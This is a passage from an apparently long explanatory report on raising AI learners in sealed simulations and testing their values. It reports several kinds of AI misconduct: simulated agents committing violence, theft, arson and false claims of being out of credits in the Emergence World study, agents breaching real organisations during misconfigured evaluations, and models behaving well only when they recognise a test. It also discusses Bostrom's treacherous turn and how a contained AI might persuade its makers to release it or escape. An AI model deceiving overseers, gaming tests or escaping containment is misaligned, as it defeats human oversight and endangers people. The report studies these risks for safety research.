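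Byrnes has described two such drives. The first makes it pleasant when someone we care about is happy and unpleasant when that person suffers. The second makes it pleasant when others think well of us. The difference matters when nobody is watching. If $u$ is how much the learner minds its playmate's distress, taking the toy is now worth

$$V = 1 - wp - u.$$

With $w = 3$ and $u = 0$, a learner that knows the caregiver has left the room will take the toy, because $p$ is zero. With $u = 1.5$, taking the toy is worth −0.5 even when the caregiver is gone, so the learner leaves it alone. The human desire for approval must be more complicated than $wp$, since people can feel ashamed of things nobody saw.

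The hardest scientific problem is explaining how an inherited circuit detects its cue. Evolution could not have specified what a particular friend would look like, or which brain cells would represent the thought that this friend is sad. Byrnes has proposed mechanisms, but neuroscientists have not established the details.

Even with a correct account of human social instincts, developers would have to choose which ones to copy, because they also include envy, revenge and favouritism, which few people would want in an AI. A sympathy reward can also have loopholes. For example, if $u$ depends on seeing the playmate cry, the learner can avoid the penalty by looking away.

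An outer loop like the one Dupoux and colleagues propose might find social drives by search if the simulated lifetimes reward cooperation. Developers would then have to find out whether the search produced concern for others or a tendency to cooperate only when that benefits the system. The same question applies to Jacob Cannell's plan to raise AI systems in simulated societies.

### Emergence World and the effect of company

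Children also learn from the people around them, so anyone who raises an AI in a virtual society has to consider its companions. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an AI agent's conduct depends on the agents it lives with by running five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. In each of four towns, one language model controlled all ten agents. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

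Each town had more than 40 locations, and the agents had over 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking and voting. Their memories and diaries carried over from day to day. An agent died if its energy ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. The rules prohibited violence, theft, arson and deception, but the agents had working tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

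The table takes offence totals from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's announcement of the study, and rates and deception counts from Akkil and colleagues. Offences here are acts of violence, theft and arson.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Offences in its own town | Offences per 100 actions, own town | Offences per 100 actions, mixed town | Confirmed deceptions in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
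| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Emergence AI reports 352 offences in the mixed town, while Akkil and colleagues report 237. The lower figure is easier to check because the paper breaks it down by agent, for a total of 158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 arsons. Neither source explains the difference of 115. The company ran each configuration several times and may have counted a different run or a wider range of acts. The paper is also inconsistent about an agent called Flora, listing 28 arsons in the breakdown but 56 in its account of the agent's behaviour.

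A third set of counts is much higher: 1,018 violations for Gemini, 600 for the mixed town, 414 for Grok, 29 for Claude and 23 for GPT-5-mini. A language model produced these counts by classifying all 70,489 actions in the logs. It counted deception, failed attempts and agents' mentions of past crimes as violations, and Akkil and colleagues describe its output as unvalidated.

Of the 683 offences in the Gemini town, Verdict reports that 507 were physical conflicts and 111 were arsons. The remaining 65 may have been thefts. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) repeats the company's totals for the four single-model towns, so press coverage does not provide an independent check.

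A low count of offences such as assault, theft and arson is not always a sign of good values. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two offences, but they all died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to survive. The Claude agents committed none and passed dozens of laws, yet their town had the most confirmed deception. Agents there told others that they had no credits left and would shut down, although they still had some according to the records. The 18 false claims came from a handful of episodes, because a lie told to several agents was counted once for each of them.

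### How much the company mattered

Grok provides the best evidence that companions matter. Grok agents offended about ten times less often in the mixed town than in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues think the more law-abiding majority restrained them. That is plausible, but the three Grok agents in the mixed town also had a different mix of roles. The all-Grok town included a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommended physical confrontation. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that role. The model clearly mattered too, since the risk researcher offended in 3.6% of its actions under Grok in the all-Grok town and 0.07% under Claude in the mixed town.

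Agents running on the same model also behaved very differently among the same agents. In the mixed town, the Gemini agents Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 offences, while Anchor, the third Gemini agent and the conflict mediator, committed three.

Offences in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten died. According to Verdict, one agent voted to remove both itself and its partner after they had turned to arson, and Emergence AI names the agent that voted for its own removal as Mira. If the worst offenders had gone, the count could have stopped rising without the survivors behaving any better.

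Emergence AI draws its strongest conclusion from Claude, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from others. The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade did nothing else of the kind in 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name and role had committed no offences in 1,826 actions. If the chance of an offence per action had been the same in both towns, a clean record that long would still have had a probability of

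$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{4122}\right)^{1826} \approx 0.26.$$

The three acts were also all part of one quarrel, which makes a clean record elsewhere even less surprising. The other nine agents in the Claude town committed no offences either, so the difference between the towns is probably real. But nobody burned down Kade's home there. Kade may have had the same tendency to retaliate in both towns and been provoked enough to act on it in only one.

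The instructions also gave the agents incentives to break rules. Each agent had a need called Influence, and its prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to replenish it, but also described physical violence as criminal. A thief could take up to ten credits, more than three times what an agent started with. The experiment therefore tested how models act when they have an incentive to break a rule, which is useful to know but doesn't show how they acquire values.

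The agents were also language models whose training had finished before the experiment began. Their stored memories changed during the 15 days, but their weights did not. Living among agents that behave badly could do more lasting harm to a young learner whose weights change with each experience. To separate the effects of surroundings, memory and training, researchers could move an agent like Kade to a peaceful town, once with its memories and once without, then repeat the test with agents that had trained in each town.

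Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town, with the same ten roles each time and with cheaper models instead of each company's best. They describe their results as illustrations that do not support causal claims about the models. They also have a commercial interest in the subject, because Emergence AI builds agent systems for businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, mathematical proof that a system cannot break certain rules. The company has released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can at least check the counts.

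### Why a childlike appearance can mislead

Zhu says that Tong Tong is "just like a real human child". People who have spent time with small children know roughly what a four-year-old can understand, how much damage one can do and how one responds to a scolding. Seeing the figure on the screen encourages them to expect the same from the program, although nobody has tested it for many of these traits.

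A child's age summarizes their abilities well because those abilities tend to develop together. Assigning an age to a system like SIMA 2 would be misleading, because it could write programs while still a beginner at games. A developer who thought of such a system as a toddler might give it tools that nobody would give a capable stranger.

The label can also make people too confident that a system will grow out of bad behaviour. When TongTong 2.0 refused to go to bed without a reward, it looked like a child going through a phase. Many such phases pass in children because their brains mature and other people respond to them in familiar ways. A neural network does not mature as a child's brain does. If refusing earns rewards and training reinforces whatever earns them, the system will refuse more often.

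Theories of developmental stages carry a similar risk. A tester who sees a system reason abstractly may assume that it has reached the matching ethical stage, as Bugaj and Goertzel's scheme might suggest. But a machine's moral development will follow its intellectual development only if its design or training produces both. Dupoux and colleagues warn that people may trust a humanlike learner too much, though they have not measured the effect. Developers could reduce the risk by publishing separate results for each ability and for how a system behaves when its goals conflict with its instructions, instead of a single developmental age.

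### The moral status of the learner

Appearance is an equally poor guide to whether the learner deserves moral concern. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for AGI*, point out that people generally do not hold children or animals morally responsible but still regard children as moral patients, beings to whom others have duties. An immature system might therefore matter morally long before it could be held responsible for its actions, and the difficult question is whether it can suffer. A negative reward is weak evidence of suffering. If every episode has the same length, developers can add 10 to the reward at every step without changing which policy is best, which turns a punishment of −1 into a reward of 9. A signal that interrupts everything the system is doing, persists and dominates its later memories would be more like animal pain, but researchers have no agreed test for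 whether the system feels anything. This uncertainty matters most for designs that run millions of simulated lifetimes, because any suffering would be repeated millions of times. It also complicates safety work, since a pain-like signal may keep a robot away from a hot stove, and a sympathy drive would deliberately make one learner's distress unpleasant for another.

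## Keeping the learner inside its world

Developers who cannot tell whether a learner has acquired good values can keep it in its simulation until they know more. But the simulation is not sealed by default, because it runs on a real computer, and people put information into it and use what comes out.

### Three connections to the outside

The learner and its simulator run on real computers with operating systems, stored files and often network connections. When OpenAI's hide-and-seek players exploited mistakes in the simulated physics to ride on boxes, the effects stayed inside the game. But the simulator processes each action as data, and a mistake in the underlying software could let an action have effects outside the game. If an odd series of movements disrupted the program and raised the score, training would reinforce those movements, just as it reinforced riding on boxes. Developers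 can reduce this risk with ordinary computer security, such as limiting the learner to a short list of actions and running the simulator on a machine without a network connection.

Outside information also enters the simulated world. The learner can infer little from a hand-coded landscape of blocks about the people who built it, but a world learned from real video may contain street signs, screens and faces that nobody deliberately put there. Teachers who enter the world to talk to the learner bring in a human language and information about whatever they mention.

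Finally, a simulation is useful only if people use what it produces. They read scores, watch recordings and sometimes copy the trained network into a robot. Each of these is a channel out of the simulation, and its capacity limits what the learner can send through it. Ten pass-or-fail results carry at most 10 bits, so the developers can receive only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different reports, too few for the learner to argue a case. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits and contains everything the learner has retained. Even a narrow channel can do harm, though, because one mistaken "pass" may be enough for developers to release a dangerous system.

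### Chalmers and the leakproof world

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), a paper on what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people and designed still better machines, the philosopher David Chalmers argued for developing AI in simulated worlds. AI systems that live among people could compete with them for space and resources. Systems in a virtual world could not act directly on the physical one, and people could watch them develop. Their makers would let them out only after understanding them well and finding them benign. Chalmers called the ideal version, from which nothing escapes, a "leakproof singularity".

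He then argued that a completely leakproof world would be impossible or at least pointless. An AI system is useful only if it has some effect on people, and even watching it lets information out. If simulated beings claimed to have a cure for a disease but said they had to leave their world to deliver it, some observers would want to let them out. A system far more intelligent than people might infer enough about its makers to know what would persuade them.

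Chalmers still saw value in simulation, because a simulated world can be more or less leakproof. He recommended that the makers avoid talking to the systems and keep information about themselves out of the world. A system only somewhat more intelligent than people would then struggle to influence makers it knew almost nothing about, which would give them time to study it.

### The simbox

Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) develops a similar idea into an engineering plan. Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about AI and the brain, calls his sealed world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. Developers would raise agents with different designs in simboxes, find out which designs produce intelligent agents that help others, and only then train the best design for use in the real world.

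The agents would live in small societies and have to cooperate and compete to survive. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model. A more complex one might resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would be as lifelike as the world in *The Matrix*. No simbox would contain modern technology. The agents would have no words for computation or simulation, and they would never have perceived any other world. Cannell compares them to a genius born in a village around 400 BCE, who might become a Plato but would more likely become a farmer. He considers the risk of escape close to zero.

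Cannell replaces technology with magic so that developers can still see how an agent uses great power. Agents have practical reasons to work out how spells function, which tests their intelligence, and some spells can stand in for nuclear weapons or other dangerous inventions. In the final test, one agent gains enough magic to rule its world. It can give up its life to revive and empower all the others, or keep its power at their expense. Developers could also run several worlds in parallel, copy the losing agents out and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in.

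Panels of people would score how the agents treat one another, and specialised AI models would learn to predict these scores so that developers could test on a larger scale. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts and memories. For most agents, little or nothing except the scores would leave the simbox. Cannell would transfer an agent's full knowledge only if the expected benefit were high compared with the risk. He suggests archiving agents that may matter morally, for about $100 a year each, so that people could revive them later. Developers would have to guard that archive as carefully as the simbox.

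Because the agents never receive their scores, Cannell expects that they will not learn to deceive their judges. Withholding the scores protects each agent's training, but developers would still use them to choose between designs. Suppose that 2% of designs produce agents that care about others, another 2% produce agents that only seem to, and the judges cannot tell them apart. If all the other designs fail, half of the designs that pass produce agents that only seem to care. Repeating the test with the same judges would not improve that proportion, so the plan depends heavily on whether the judges can interpret the agents' thoughts.

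Cannell worries more about religion than about escape. In the earlier example of the playmate's toy, where the theft was worth $V = 1 - wp - u$, an agent that believes in an all-seeing, disapproving god acts as if $p$, the chance of being seen, were 1. If $w$, its dislike of disapproval, is 3,

$$V = 1 - 3 - u = -2 - u.$$

The agent leaves the toy alone even if $u$, its concern for the playmate, is zero, so we can't tell from its good behaviour how much it cares. Believing that it will be rewarded or punished for how it treats others spoils a test in the same way as evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose religions do not reward or punish agents for how they treat others. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism and Greek philosophy.

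### From selfish child to altruistic adult

The designs that Cannell wants to test would start out selfish. A new agent needs a reason to explore before it understands anyone else, so he proposes empowerment, an intrinsic reward that measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability, and each reliably takes it to a different place. Its actions then carry $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information about its future. If someone locks it in a cell where every action leaves it in the same place, its actions carry 0 bits. An agent with this drive therefore has a reason to avoid confinement, and Cannell calls the drive "quite obviously dangerous" on its own.

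As the agent grows up among others, it learns to predict what they want. The design then connects these predictions to the agent's own motivation, so that by adulthood it works to empower others. If this happens too early, the agent may not learn enough, and if it happens too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish. Cannell expects scores for altruism to vary during childhood, so developers would need to test each design many times.

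Making the connection requires finding where a network represents another's wishes, a difficulty that Byrnes's social drives also face. Cannell thinks brains solve this with crude inborn detectors. A baby's face detector is little more than a smiley-face detector, but it responds to many of the same sights as the better face recognition that develops later, and this overlap helps the brain find the right circuit. Engineers could locate the circuit for others' wishes in one trained agent and use it to guide the development of the next.

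In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes agrees with much of this mechanism but expects human drives to be more complicated. He argues that infants cannot calculate what will empower them, so evolution gave them approximations such as a fear of heights. Approximations tend to fail in new environments. Cannell responds that infants do learn from a general drive for information and control, and that even the desire for status grows out of that drive. If Byrnes is right, a design with simple drives might produce altruism in the simbox that does not last outside it.

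### Realism and computing cost

In *Blog post review* (2022), Peter McCluskey is sympathetic to simboxes but doubts that developers would have enough computing power to make them realistic. He thinks a small village would probably expose many kinds of psychopathy, but developers would need a larger society to see how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world seemed to have enough resources for enormous computers, the agent might try to build one. The simulator could not run it, and the agent might realize from the failure that its world was a simulation.

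Cannell replied that minds in a simbox would be separate from its matter, so an agent could not build a computer there. He also expects the agents to use most of the computing power. As in a video game, the simulator would compute only what an agent can observe, and simple characters could fill the rest of the world. He estimates that 1,000 high-end graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once if the agents shared most of their learned knowledge. McCluskey remained sceptical. The more knowledge the agents share, the less variety there is among the minds that developers can test.

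Cannell also estimated the cost of raising one brain-sized system. It would perform about $10^{16}$ operations a second for 30 years, which is roughly $10^9$ seconds:

$$10^{16} \times 10^{9} = 10^{25} \text{ operations}.$$

At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a single processor would need $10^{10}$ seconds, or a little over 300 years. Cannell put the price at less than 10 million dollars. He argues that developers who already train their designs in simulations would need only one more run, the final one outside the simbox. If finding a good design took 20 runs, the extra run would add 5%.

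A reader objected that the runs inside the simbox would cost far more. Current models learn from existing human text, but most of that text would reveal what a simbox is meant to hide, so the simulated society would have to produce its own culture. Cannell himself equates the text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with about 5,000 years of human experience. A hundred agents would each have to live for 50 years to gain as much.

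Cannell answered that an agent should need only about 20 years of experience, which many copies could gather in parallel about 100 times faster. This estimate assumes that agents can learn about as efficiently as people. Developers could also give a fantasy world its own books and history, as long as they left out modern knowledge. These measures would reduce the burden considerably, but testing each design in ten worlds would increase the number of runs from 20 to 200.

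McCluskey expects the approach to fail by default, either because of its cost or because developers release systems after too little testing. But in a later comment on Cannell's post, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he called the simbox a valuable guide to safe testing even if the rest of the post turns out to be wrong.

### What the tests could miss

A critic in the discussion supported sandbox tests but worried that the same design could turn out safe in a simbox and dangerous in the real world. Cannell agreed that simboxes don't guarantee a good design. He thinks developers can deal with the difference by testing a wide range of situations, because altruism doesn't depend on the details of a world's physics. This is plausible for an agent that has learned to care about others in general. But the CoinRun agent ignored the coin because its training had never separated the coin from the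 end of the level. Similarly, an agent raised in a village might learn to care about the people it can see and ignore distant people affected by its decisions.

Self-improvement is harder to test. If an agent brewed a potion that made it twice as intelligent, developers could give it more computing power, but they could not simulate a better learning method that they had not yet discovered. Cannell replied that brains already learn very efficiently, which leaves less room for a sudden leap, and that developers could add new methods to the simbox as they found them. McCluskey's intuition is that there is less than a 1% chance that a system would improve itself rapidly outside the simbox but not inside it. Another reader thought that an AI much better at programming than people could probably get far more intelligence out of the same hardware.

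The results may also be hard to interpret. McCluskey expected a good simbox to show clearly whether an agent helps others or tries to conquer the world. Cannell pointed out that a well-meaning agent might take control to stop a dangerous one, and said developers should judge the well-meaning agent by what it does afterwards. That test may be reasonable in a fantasy world that developers can restart, but in the real world people would have to accept the takeover before they learned what the agent would do with its control.

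### The price of a richer world

Developers could make the tests more informative by making the simulated world more like ours, but the learner would also find out more about what lies outside it. They can test whether a learner shares food in a famine by simulating a village. To test whether it would falsify computer records, they have to give it computers and explain what the records are for. The learner might then begin to wonder what kind of machine could produce its own world. Using magic in place of computers avoids some of this, but a learner that is careful with spells will not necessarily be careful with software.

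This trade-off is McCluskey's main concern about simbox design. He is fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their highest priority, but moderately worried about what would happen when they balanced it against other goals. His suggestion to train a new learner for each richer world would help, because developers could study a design in simple worlds before exposing any agent to more knowledge.

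Another proposal would place the learner in a world very close to ours but with a few false details, such as software weaknesses that do not exist in reality. An attempt to exploit one would alert the developers. This would test behaviour under more realistic temptation than a fantasy world can offer. However, the learner would know a lot about the real world, and the test would work only if the learner did not recognise the false details.

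### Why the plan needs a blank start

The simbox works only if the learner doesn't know about the outside world. Developers can keep a blank-start learner ignorant by controlling what they put into the simulated world. The method fails for a pretrained learner such as SIMA 2, which would know about computers from Gemini even in a simulated medieval village. Cannell advises against using a simbox for a system trained on much of the internet. Such a system could be difficult to contain, and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test.

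An agent that starts with no knowledge could still learn about computers from inside its simulated world. In Cannell's simplest simbox, the world is generated by a language model trained on text that mentions computers, so one careless description could introduce the idea to the agents. Cannell also considers letting people enter the world as characters to guide young agents. Developers would therefore have to check what the world generator and the teachers reveal, as well as what the learner does.

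OpenAI's agents probably attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation meant to be isolated (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

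These incidents are weak evidence about blank-start learners. The agents were capable pretrained systems that already knew about software and networks, and they were being tested on their hacking skills. A blank-start learner raised in a simulated village would lack the knowledge needed to do serious harm deliberately. The incidents are better evidence about developers, who can misconfigure a test environment whatever kind of learner they put in it. If developers accidentally connected a village simulator to a network, the learner probably would not know what it had reached, but training could still reinforce what it did there.

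## Whether good early behaviour predicts later behaviour

Developers who keep a learner in a simulation eventually have to decide whether to let it out, and most of their evidence will be how it behaved while it was weak. David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence expects that evidence to be valuable. As WIRED reported in 2026, he argues that simulation lets researchers see how an agent treats others, including agents less intelligent than itself. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of his October 2026 appearance on its AI podcast, *Training Data*, he wants researchers to work out in simulation how superintelligences can coexist before anything is deployed in the real world.

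The test works much better if it includes less intelligent companions. In the earlier example of a toy that a learner could steal from a playmate, the theft is worth $V = 1 - wp - u$, where $p$ is the chance of punishment, $w$ is how much the learner minds it, and $u$ is how much the learner minds the playmate's distress. If $w$ is 3 and a playmate of equal strength punishes half of all thefts, stealing is worth −0.5 to a learner with no concern for others ($u = 0$) and −2 to one with real concern ($u = 1.5$), so both leave the toy alone. A much weaker playmate might punish only one theft in ten. Stealing is then worth 0.7 to the first learner and −0.8 to the second, so only the first steals and a tester can tell them apart.

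In a simulation, developers can easily copy a learner, make the copy suddenly much stronger than its companions, and see what it does with the advantage while the original carries on as before.

FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) found no papers or benchmark results from the company as of 14 November 2026, although Silver intends to share the science it develops in simulation. He forecasts strong evidence within a year and superintelligence in three years. If he is right, researchers will have about two years to find out whether the behaviour of early learners helps predict that of later ones.

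Earlier work on blank-start learners gives some reason for caution. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, no new stage of play emerged between about 110 million and 380 million games, when the seekers began riding on boxes. They hadn't discovered the trick before then, rather than having concealed a plan to use it. Its absence over those 270 million games therefore didn't show that they would never use it.

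### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a weak AI whose goals conflict with its makers' wishes may realise that they will correct it or shut it down if it acts on those goals, and so cooperate until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. He called its later switch to pursuing its own goals the "treacherous turn". He pointed out that behaving well in confinement is useful to friendly and unfriendly systems alike, so good behaviour there does little to tell them apart. The record may even improve as the system becomes more intelligent and makes fewer mistakes, which could persuade its makers that smarter systems are safer.

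The turn can happen without deceit. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it is powerful enough, it may find that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its behaviour would then change because it has more options, even though its goal is the same.

Deceit requires more of the learner, which must have a lasting goal, be aware that someone is judging it, and be able to plan, all at the same time.

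Early in training, updates keep changing what a learner tends to do. A learner can't follow a plan that takes millions of updates if its goal lasts for only a few thousand. Goals can become more stable later, as the CoinRun agent's did, but further training still corrected that agent's goal. A goal would be harder to remove if the learner behaved well whenever it was being trained, because training would have no bad behaviour to correct.

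A blank-start learner can find out that thefts go unpunished when the caregiver is out of the room. It could then hide its thefts from the caregiver, but not from developers who record everything in the simulation. To deceive the developers, it would have to work out that its world has observers it cannot perceive. A pretrained learner probably already knows about AI testing, so it could suspect from the start that such observers exist.

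The discount factor gives a rough idea of how much planning is necessary. Suppose that acting on a hidden goal now is worth 1 and leads to correction, while acting on it after release, $n$ steps later, is worth 100. Waiting is better only if

$$100\,\gamma^{n} > 1, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad n < \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln \gamma}.$$

With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the wait $n$ has to be below about 1,530 steps, or 77 seconds at 20 steps a second. For a one-day wait to be worthwhile, the discount factor would have to be above about 0.999997. This calculation describes what training rewards and does not limit the goals a network could develop. A pretrained learner can also reason in words about next month, whatever discount its game training used.

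When a blank-start learner at DreamerV3's level behaves well, the reason is almost certainly simpler than strategy. It may be too clumsy to do anything else, so testers should record attempted thefts as well as successful ones. If such a learner acquires a bad goal before it can plan or understand that it is being judged, it will probably act on the goal openly for a while, and attentive developers could catch it then. Nobody knows how long that period would last. A pretrained learner may not have one at all, since it already has that understanding and some ability to plan when the simulation starts to shape its goals.

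### How much a pass should change a tester's mind

Suppose that testers begin with even odds that an agent is safe, and that a safe agent passes their test 99% of the time. If an unsafe agent passes 30% of the time, the probability that an agent is safe once it has passed is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.30} \approx 0.77.$$

If an unsafe agent passes 95% of the time, the result is

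$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51.$$

Testers learn almost nothing from a pass on the second test, although safe agents do equally well on both. A pass is stronger evidence of safety when unsafe agents fail more often, but testers rarely know how often they fail, because measuring it would require a supply of agents already known to be unsafe. A failure is more informative, lowering the probability that the agent is safe to about 1% on the first test and 17% on the second.

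Repeating a good test seems to solve the problem. If the results are independent, five passes in a row on the first test raise the probability of safety to 99.7%. But an agent that hides its goal in one test will probably hide it in the next. Suppose that one unsafe agent in ten does this and passes as reliably as a safe one, while the other nine pass 30% of the time. After $n$ passes, the probability is

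$$P(\text{safe} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.99^{n}}{0.99^{n} + 0.1 \times 0.99^{n} + 0.9 \times 0.30^{n}}.$$

One pass gives 73% and five give just under 91%. Further passes barely raise the figure, because it can never exceed $1/1.1$, or about 91%. The first few tests catch nearly all the agents that make no effort to hide, but more tests of the same kind cannot catch those that do hide. To exceed 91%, testers need a test that the hidden agents would fail, or a way to examine the network itself.

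### What a clean record can rule out

Testers may also want to know how often an agent fails. If it fails with probability $p$ in each of 300 independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is given by

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

If a learner completes about 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but they can't rule out lower rates. A learner that failed in 1% of cases and made 10,000 decisions a day would fail 100 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

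A simulator can run three million trials, which is an advantage over testing on physical robots. Making the trials independent is harder. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten situations repeated 30 times each, and the learner always does the same thing in the same situation. The testers have then effectively run ten trials, and the learner could still fail in up to 26% of situations.

The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. A learner that has never stolen a toy may never have had the chance to steal anything it badly wanted. The treacherous turn is an extreme case, in which the agent behaves differently only once it is strong enough to succeed. Testers can simulate that strength, as Silver's approach would allow, but the result means little if the agent can tell it is simulated.

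### Learners that recognise a test

Evidence on evaluation awareness comes almost entirely from pretrained language models. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

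A model can also recognise a test without being asked whether it is in one. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run.

Such a rise could make a test less informative. Suppose the unsafe agent in the earlier example passes 30% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and 99% of the time when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, a pass raises the probability that an agent is safe from 50% to 76%. If it recognises 20.6%, a pass raises the probability to only 69%. The test is still useful, but it would lose nearly all its value if recognition rose above 90%.

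Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the OpenAI model o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from its users. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But when the researchers altered the model's written reasoning, awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and lack of awareness increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests more often. Any such improvement would not carry over to situations it did not identify as tests.

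Later models have made testing harder. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehaviour in an early version of the model. But the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

These results apply most directly to pretrained learners like SIMA 2. Such a learner probably recognises when it is in a video game, and this can mislead testers. It may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, or it may steal and fight because that is how people play games, even if it would do neither in a real house.

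A blank-start learner is much less likely to recognise a test, but it would be harder to detect if it did. Researchers detected test awareness in o3 and Claude largely by reading what the models wrote as they reasoned. Testers couldn't do this with a superlearner that developed its own way of thinking, because it wouldn't reason in English. Silver thinks reasoning in human language caps what a system can achieve and, according to Sequoia Capital's summary, that monitoring such reasoning for safety is already reaching its limits.

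Researchers also disagree about what to infer from the good behaviour of today's models. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) explains that one important crux in a debate between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil was how well far more capable systems would treat people, and how relevant it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Any answer would transfer poorly to a blank-start learner, which lacks the human text and feedback that probably taught language models much of their niceness.

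### From small learners to large ones

A learner that isn't deceiving anyone may still behave differently once it is larger. One reader of Jacob Cannell's simbox proposal objected that some behaviours appear only in large systems and could undermine whatever made the small ones safe. For example, developers may design training assuming that the learner cannot alter its own workings. A larger system connected to the real world might discover that its mind runs on a machine in a particular place, and that it can change that machine. Training could not have taught it to leave the machine alone, because nothing in its simulated world corresponded to the machine.

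Cannell thinks that an AI powerful enough to be worrying could probably adjust to discovering that its mind runs on a machine. People also had to learn that their minds were physical, and for much of history they believed that mind and matter were separate. This answers only part of the objection, because a capable agent would correct its beliefs about where its mind is, but those beliefs would not determine what it wanted to do with the machine.

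Another critic suggested that an agent might wait until it had more computing power than the simulation could offer. It might also behave well for a very long time just in case its world was a simulation. A patient agent could do this on suspicion alone, without detecting the simulation. Cannell replied that his agents would lack the concepts for such a suspicion. That makes this strategy less likely, though the critic thought an advanced AI could easily guess that its world was a computation inside another one.

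Cannell's main reply to the objection from scale is that the trained agent does not have to leave the simulation. Under his plan, developers would transfer only the design and use it to raise a new agent in the real world. An agent that had been biding its time in the simulation would stay there, along with its memories and habits.

This is a good answer to the fear of releasing a deceiver, but it changes what the tests have to show. The question is no longer how often one agent misbehaves but how often the design produces an agent that does, so each upbringing counts as one trial. Suppose that developers raise 20 agents from the same design and all of them turn out well. The highest rate of bad outcomes consistent with this, at the same 95% confidence, is

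$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

Up to one in seven later agents could still turn out badly. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 upbringings, which could cost up to $3 billion at Cannell's estimate of under $10 million each. Sharing most of the learned knowledge between agents, as he suggests, would reduce the cost, but the upbringings would no longer be independent trials.

Even 300 successes would be evidence about agents of the size and upbringing that developers had tested. Size can matter a great deal. In Harwani and Zheng's experiments with random labels, results from small networks underestimated how well large ones would go on learning. With evaluation awareness, small models may instead make large ones look safer than they are. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for internal signs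 of this awareness in 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights and found that it increased with size. A small learner's failure to recognise a test is therefore weak evidence that a larger one won't recognise it.

Cannell argues that the only reliable way to convince others that a system works is to show it working, as the Wright brothers had to do with powered flight. Arguments alone will not settle whether a design is safe, but a demonstration is weaker evidence for a learning system than for an aircraft. A learning system may behave differently when it is being tested, which an aircraft does not. Engineers also have well-tested theory for predicting how a larger aircraft will fly, and developers have no comparable theory for predicting the values of a larger learning system. They could start to build one by raising learners of several sizes, predicting how the next size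 will behave, and checking each prediction before going further. A wrong prediction at a tenth of the final size would be an early warning. A run of correct predictions would be good evidence for the design, except about behaviour that first appears at the final size.

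## How researchers assess the risk

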